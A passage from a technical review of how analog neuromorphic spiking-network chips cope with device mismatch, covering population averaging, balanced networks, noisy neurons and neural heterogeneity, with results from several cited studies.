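| 4 | 10% | 11.4% |
| 16 | 5% | 7.9% |
| 64 | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| 256 | 1.3% | 6.4% |

Averaging over a population does not remove errors that its neurons share. These can come from a bias current that is wrong for the whole core, or from a missing spike in an earlier neuron that feeds the whole population. Errors in individual neuron circuits do average out, including those in thresholds and time constants. Spreading one neuron's input over many synapses averages out weight errors, but not errors in that neuron's threshold and time constants.

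Averaging over a population of neurons reduces the differences between chips, but it does not remove errors that the chips share. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and a drive of 1.02, and mismatch gives the drive a standard deviation of 0.1. The neuron fires in training, but only 58% of its copies fire on real chips. In a population of 100 such neurons, about 58 fire on each chip, so the next layer receives little more than half of the intended input. Because this shortfall is nearly the same on every chip, training with simulated mismatch can correct for it.

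### The cost of a population

Averaging over sixteen neurons instead of using one reduces the spread to a quarter. Giving each transistor sixteen times the area has about the same effect, by Pelgrom's law. In both cases precision grows only with the square root of the area. Copying whole neurons probably takes more area, because each copy also needs its own digital memory, which has no mismatch to average out. On DYNAP-SE this memory holds 64 12-bit addresses per neuron.

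The number of synapses also grows with p², where p is the population size, if every neuron in one population connects to every neuron in the next. A DYNAP-SE neuron accepts at most 64 inputs, so with populations of eight it can receive input from only eight of them. The chip sends p times as many spikes unless each neuron fires less.

A population of neurons averages out temporal noise and keeps working if one of its neurons fails. Zendrikov and colleagues point out that the developer can also choose the population size after the chip is made, and even change it during operation. Transistor sizes, by contrast, are fixed once the chip is designed.

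Larger currents also reduce the variation between neurons. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) reports simulations in which firing rates varied by more than 30% between neurons at picoampere currents, and 20% to 25% of the neurons did not fire regularly. Larger bias currents reduced the spread to about 10% but increased power consumption.

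### Clusters on a physical chip

To test averaging on a physical DYNAP-SE chip, Zendrikov and colleagues drove all 256 neurons of one core with the same regular train of 200 spikes per second. They set the shared parameters so that the neurons fired at 50 Hz on average, and recorded for one second. They then sorted the neurons into clusters of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and calculated how much the mean firing rate varied between clusters. They repeated the random sorting ten times. The variation fell in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the number of neurons per cluster, as expected for independent errors.

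Single circuits typically vary by 10% to 20%. By the square-root law, averaging over 16 neurons reduces this spread to 2.5% to 5%, and averaging over 128 reduces it to 0.9% to 1.8%. However, the comparison took place within one core, so it could not have detected an error that shifted every cluster in the core equally.

The neurons also fire irregularly, so precision depends on how long the chip counts spikes. Zendrikov and colleagues varied this time from 20 ms to 5 s. They report that clusters of 8 or 16 neurons reach the equivalent of 8 bits in 100 to 200 ms, while 14 bits take 128 neurons. These bits can't be equivalent to the bits of a stored weight. One part in 2¹⁴ is 0.006%, and since 128 neurons reduce the spread only elevenfold, single neurons would have to match to within 0.07%. The square-root law is a safer guide to a population's precision.

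Connections between clusters can remove errors that averaging leaves. In another experiment on the chip, 16 clusters of eight neurons represented a value by the position of the most active cluster. Neighbouring clusters excited each other, and a group of 20 inhibitory neurons suppressed them all, so strong activity grew and weak activity died out. Activity still peaked in the right place when 30% of the inputs were silenced and, in a separate test, when the inputs were distorted by 20%. Without input, however, the peak drifted, so the network could not store the value.

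### An early test on Spikey

An older experiment shows how a network's structure can protect it without deliberate copies. In *Robustness from structure*, Petrovici, Schroeder and colleagues (2017) trained a spiking network in software to recognise six handwritten digits, then ran its hidden neurons on the Spikey chip. The network had 144 input, 50 hidden and six output neurons. It was a spiking version of a Boltzmann machine, which represents probabilities by how often its neurons are active.

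Such networks are normally sensitive to timing, because a spike that arrives late gives the receiving neuron outdated information about the sender. But each hidden neuron here receives input from 144 input neurons and only six output neurons, so most of its input comes from the image. Since the image does not change during a trial, only the average firing rates of the input neurons matter, and delays have almost no effect.

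Simulations confirmed this for the delays, the irregular refractory periods and the membrane time constants measured on Spikey. Rounding the weights to 4 bits did the most harm, lowering accuracy by about 5.6%. With all four distortions, accuracy on test images fell from 86.6% to 78.1%. The physical chip reached 80.7% without retraining, with the output layer run in software.

The comparison did not include fixed variation between the weights, so it does not show that rounding is worse than mismatch. The test set had only 20 images per digit, and the experimenters had picked the 50 neurons that responded best. Even so, two of those neurons classified at chance level when used alone, but they barely reduced the performance of the whole network.

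### Learning with populations of two

Small populations may be enough if the network can also learn on the chip. Saponati, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training*, simulated a network in which each output neuron has two control neurons. One of them fires when the output neuron is less active than it should be, the other when it is too active. Their spikes push the output neuron towards its target rate. The same feedback also determines the learning:

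Δwᵢⱼ = η · Iᵢ · sⱼ

where η is the learning rate, Iᵢ the feedback current into neuron i, and sⱼ a spike from input j. If the neuron fires too little, the feedback is positive and the weights of its active inputs grow. The control neurons switch off after training.

The rule doesn't need a computer to calculate gradients, so it could run on the chip itself, where mismatch would be present while the network learns. In the simulation, Saponati and colleagues varied each parameter of the output and control neurons independently by up to 20%. Accuracy was stable up to 10% mismatch and clearly lower above that. Replacing each output and control neuron with two neurons restored accuracy at 20% mismatch to its level without mismatch. Accuracy declined slightly with larger populations.

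Averaging alone does not fully explain this recovery. Using two neurons reduces a 20% spread to 14%, but single neurons had worked only with spreads of up to 10%. Perhaps learning corrected some of the remaining spread, or the limit for single neurons is closer to 14% than to 10%.

The network also had little accuracy to lose on this task, because a network with one layer of weights can't solve Yin-Yang properly. This one reached 63%, compared with 66% for a non-spiking equivalent and about 95% for the networks with a hidden layer on BrainScaleS-2. Saponati and colleagues name deeper networks and tests on physical chips as the next steps.

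### Balanced networks that imitate a trained network

In a balanced network, unlike in a plain population, neurons react to each other's errors through fast inhibitory connections. Büchel and colleagues use such a network in *Supervised training of spiking neural networks for robust deployment*, aiming to copy one set of weights to every chip.

They first train a non-spiking recurrent network by ordinary backpropagation. Its internal activity over time then becomes the target for a larger spiking network. A fixed matrix F translates the spikes into an estimate of this activity, and the membrane potentials follow

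dV/dt = −λ · V + input − Ω_f · o + Ω_s · o + k · Fᵀ · e

Here λ is the leak rate, o the spikes of the network's own neurons and e the difference between the target activity and the estimate. The slow connections Ω_s learn to reproduce the target's behaviour through changes proportional to e. The factor k sets how strongly the error steers the network during training. Büchel and colleagues found that k has to fall during training, or the network comes to depend on a correction it won't have later. If k falls too early, the network strays from the target and learns the wrong connections.

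The fast connections Ω_f follow from F and need no training. Each neuron's potential roughly measures a part of the signal that the spikes have not yet represented. When a neuron fires, the fast connections lower the potentials of neurons that would represent the same part. If a neuron stays silent because its threshold is too high, it doesn't inhibit the others, so their potentials keep rising until another neuron fires in its place.

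Büchel and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, the network receives two pulses in a row, each positive or negative, and reports whether their signs differ. A spiking network of 320 neurons did this almost perfectly. The second task was to detect a spoken wake phrase against background noise. A spiking network of 768 neurons reached about 87% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the non-spiking original.

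The comparison with other methods used ten trained networks per method, each tested with ten random draws of mismatch in weights, thresholds, biases and time constants at every mismatch level. The other methods were a reservoir, which is a random recurrent network in which only the readout learns; FORCE, which also trains a spiking network to imitate a non-spiking one; and backpropagation through time with a surrogate gradient. The table gives the mean squared error of the output.

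| Method | 10% mismatch | 20% mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced network | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Backpropagation through time | 0.308 | 0.565 |
| FORCE | 0.301 | 0.953 |
| Reservoir | 6.19 | 10.5 |

Mismatch of 20% increased the balanced network's error fivefold from 0.009, but the error was still far below those of the other networks. FORCE imitates the same kind of target and had about 20 times the error, which suggests that imitation alone does not make a network robust.

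The errors are not fully comparable, because Büchel and colleagues measured the balanced and FORCE networks against the non-spiking network's output and the other two against the ideal answer. More importantly, none of the competing networks was trained with noise. Backpropagation with noise injection would have been a stronger baseline.

Other methods outperformed the balanced network under some kinds of error. With weights rounded to 4 bits after training, its median accuracy was 81%, compared with 87% for backpropagation through time. At 2 bits, both were near chance. FORCE was the most robust to thermal noise in the membrane potential at every level tested.

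The clearest evidence that the fast feedback helps comes from a different test, in which the experimenters silenced 40% of the neurons mid-trial. The network compensated well with the fast connections and did worse without them. No such comparison exists for mismatch, and the number of neurons may also have helped there, since the spiking networks had five or six times as many neurons as the networks they imitated.

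All of these results come from simulation. DYNAP-SE2 allows 64 inputs per neuron, far too few to connect each of 768 neurons to all the others. The copy also can't perform better than the original network, and the method suits signals that change smoothly over time better than still images.

### Neurons that fire at random

*Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks* (Olin-Ammentorp, Beckmann and colleagues, 2019) argues that adding noise to a neuron can make it less sensitive to weight errors. The paper starts from the staircase response of a neuron without leak. With a hard reset, a single input and a threshold of 1, the number of input spikes the neuron needs to fire changes abruptly at weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A neuron with many inputs has many more such boundaries, and an error is more likely to cross one when more weights can be wrong.

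Random noise in a neuron's potential can soften the abrupt changes in response that small weight errors cause. In the earlier hard-reset example, the neuron needed three input spikes at a weight of 0.495 and only two at 0.505. If the potential has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second input spike makes the neuron fire in 46% of cases at the lower weight and 54% at the higher one. The weight error then changes the probability of firing by eight percentage points instead of determining whether the neuron fires. However, noise also makes the neuron less reliable when its weights are correct. At a weight of 0.6, it fails to fire after the second spike in about 2% of cases.

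Olin-Ammentorp and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to five minutes. An evolutionary search produced 66 networks without noise and 26 with it, about half of each with leaky neurons. The researchers then shifted each neuron's weights in random directions. The networks without noise began to fail at shifts of about 2% of the normalised weight range, whereas those with noise still performed well at about 20%. Leaky neurons made no significant difference.

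The noisy networks were worse to begin with. All the networks without noise balanced the pole for the full 15,000 simulation steps, but so few noisy ones managed this reliably that the researchers accepted a median of 12,000. The search also evaluated the noisy networks with the noise on, so it could only keep designs that worked despite random extra or missing spikes, much as in noise injection. The researchers did not test the networks with the noise switched off afterwards, so it is unclear whether the benefit comes from noise during the search or during operation.

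They also simulated weights with the variability measured on their own hafnium-oxide memory cells, using four resistance levels per cell and two cells per weight. A noisy network kept its full median balancing time, while one without noise got worse. They tested only one network of each kind, so this result is only an illustration.

*Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* separates the effect of the neuron from that of the training method more clearly. Each neuron in these networks draws a new random threshold at every time step. The researchers trained the networks either with surrogate gradients or by calculating firing probabilities from layer to layer, which makes the whole calculation smooth. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights of simulated networks for handwritten digits. The noise levels in the table are fractions of the largest weight.

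| Network | Accuracy at 5% noise | Accuracy at 20% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neurons, surrogate gradients | 96.0% | 29.9% |
| Random thresholds, surrogate gradients | 98.3% | 63.8% |
| Random thresholds, firing probabilities | 98.6% | 96.5% |

At 20% noise, random thresholds added 34 points and the better training method added another 33. With noisy neurons alone, the network was therefore still far from robust. Part of the difference between the two training methods may come from the weights, because the noise grew with the largest weight and the methods may produce different weight distributions.

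The random thresholds model magnetic tunnel junctions, tiny devices whose probability of switching depends on the applied voltage. A small network with measured devices as neurons classified 100 images of digits with no visible loss of accuracy compared with the simulation. This shows that the devices can supply the kind of randomness the network needs. The researchers studied tolerance to weight errors only in software.

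### Variation as a resource

Some researchers go further and treat differences between neurons as useful. Neurons with identical parameters and input all fire together, so 16 of them convey no more information than one. On DYNAP-SE, Zendrikov and colleagues fed the same irregular train of about 100 spikes per second to 16 neurons that could not fire faster than about 40 Hz. No single neuron could follow the input in detail, but their average activity did, because mismatch made them fire at different times.

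*Continuous signal sparse encoding using analog neuromorphic variability* (Costa and De Luca, 2025) uses this effect to encode signals, also on physical DYNAP-SE chips. Each neuron fires at most once per signal, and a linear decoder reads properties such as the signal's height and width from the order and spacing of the spikes. Networks of 16 and 128 neurons were tested, and the better of the two gave decoded values that had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. When all neurons had the same weights instead of deliberately different ones, so that only the chip's own variation remained, the network kept more than 60% of its performance.

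*Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning* (Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues, 2021) examined in simulation how different time constants affect accuracy. The neurons began with equal or random time constants, which were either kept fixed during training or adjusted along with the weights.

| Time constants | Event-camera digits | Gestures | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
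| Equal, fixed | 97.4% | 76.9% | 71.7% | 49.7% |
| Random, fixed | 97.5% | 79.5% | 73.7% | 53.7% |
| Equal at first, then trained | 96.6% | 81.2% | 82.7% | 56.6% |
| Random at first, then trained | 97.3% | 82.1% | 81.7% | 60.1% |

Giving neurons different time constants helps where timing matters, as in speech, but not with digits derived from still images. The second row is the relevant one for a mismatched chip. On DYNAP-SE, time constants already vary randomly between neurons, but the neurons share their settings, so training can't adjust them individually. Random time constants raised accuracy on spoken digits by only 2 points, compared with 11 for trained ones. Varying the thresholds made no appreciable difference.

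The kind of variation matters too. *Neural Heterogeneity Enables Adaptive Encoding of Time Sequences* (2025) finds that neurons with evenly distributed time constants estimate time intervals poorly, because too many recover too quickly to register long intervals. In *Neural heterogeneity controls computations in spiking neural networks*, Gast, Solla and Kennedy (2024) show in a mathematical model that variation among inhibitory neurons affects which signals pass through a network, while variation among excitatory neurons affects how the network encodes them. Manufacturing does not select for either kind of variation.

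A designer can instead choose the variation, which makes it the same in every copy of the network. Moyal, Mama and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Quantization Regularizes Spiking Neural Network Activity*, simulated an artificial nose in which 4 to 32 neurons received the same sensor signal. With graded weights, some neurons responded to weak signals and others only to strong ones, and classification was more accurate than with equal weights.

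In all these cases the network, or at least its decoder, was fitted with the variation already present, unlike a finished network that is exposed to new variation on a chip. *Neuromorphic design of a rhythmic network* (2026) describes two simulated circuits of nearly identical neurons that have to fire in a fixed order. Once the parameters varied by more than 10%, the circuit built from self-oscillating neurons quickly became unreliable, even though the comparison used its most robust version.

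The reservoir in the study by Büchel and colleagues works only because its neurons respond differently from one another, and a readout trained on those differences had an error of 0.016. Adding 5% of new mismatch after training changed the responses and raised the error to 1.25. The encoder of Costa and De Luca avoids this problem by fitting the decoder to the chip's actual responses, so a developer who moved it to another chip would probably have to refit the decoder.
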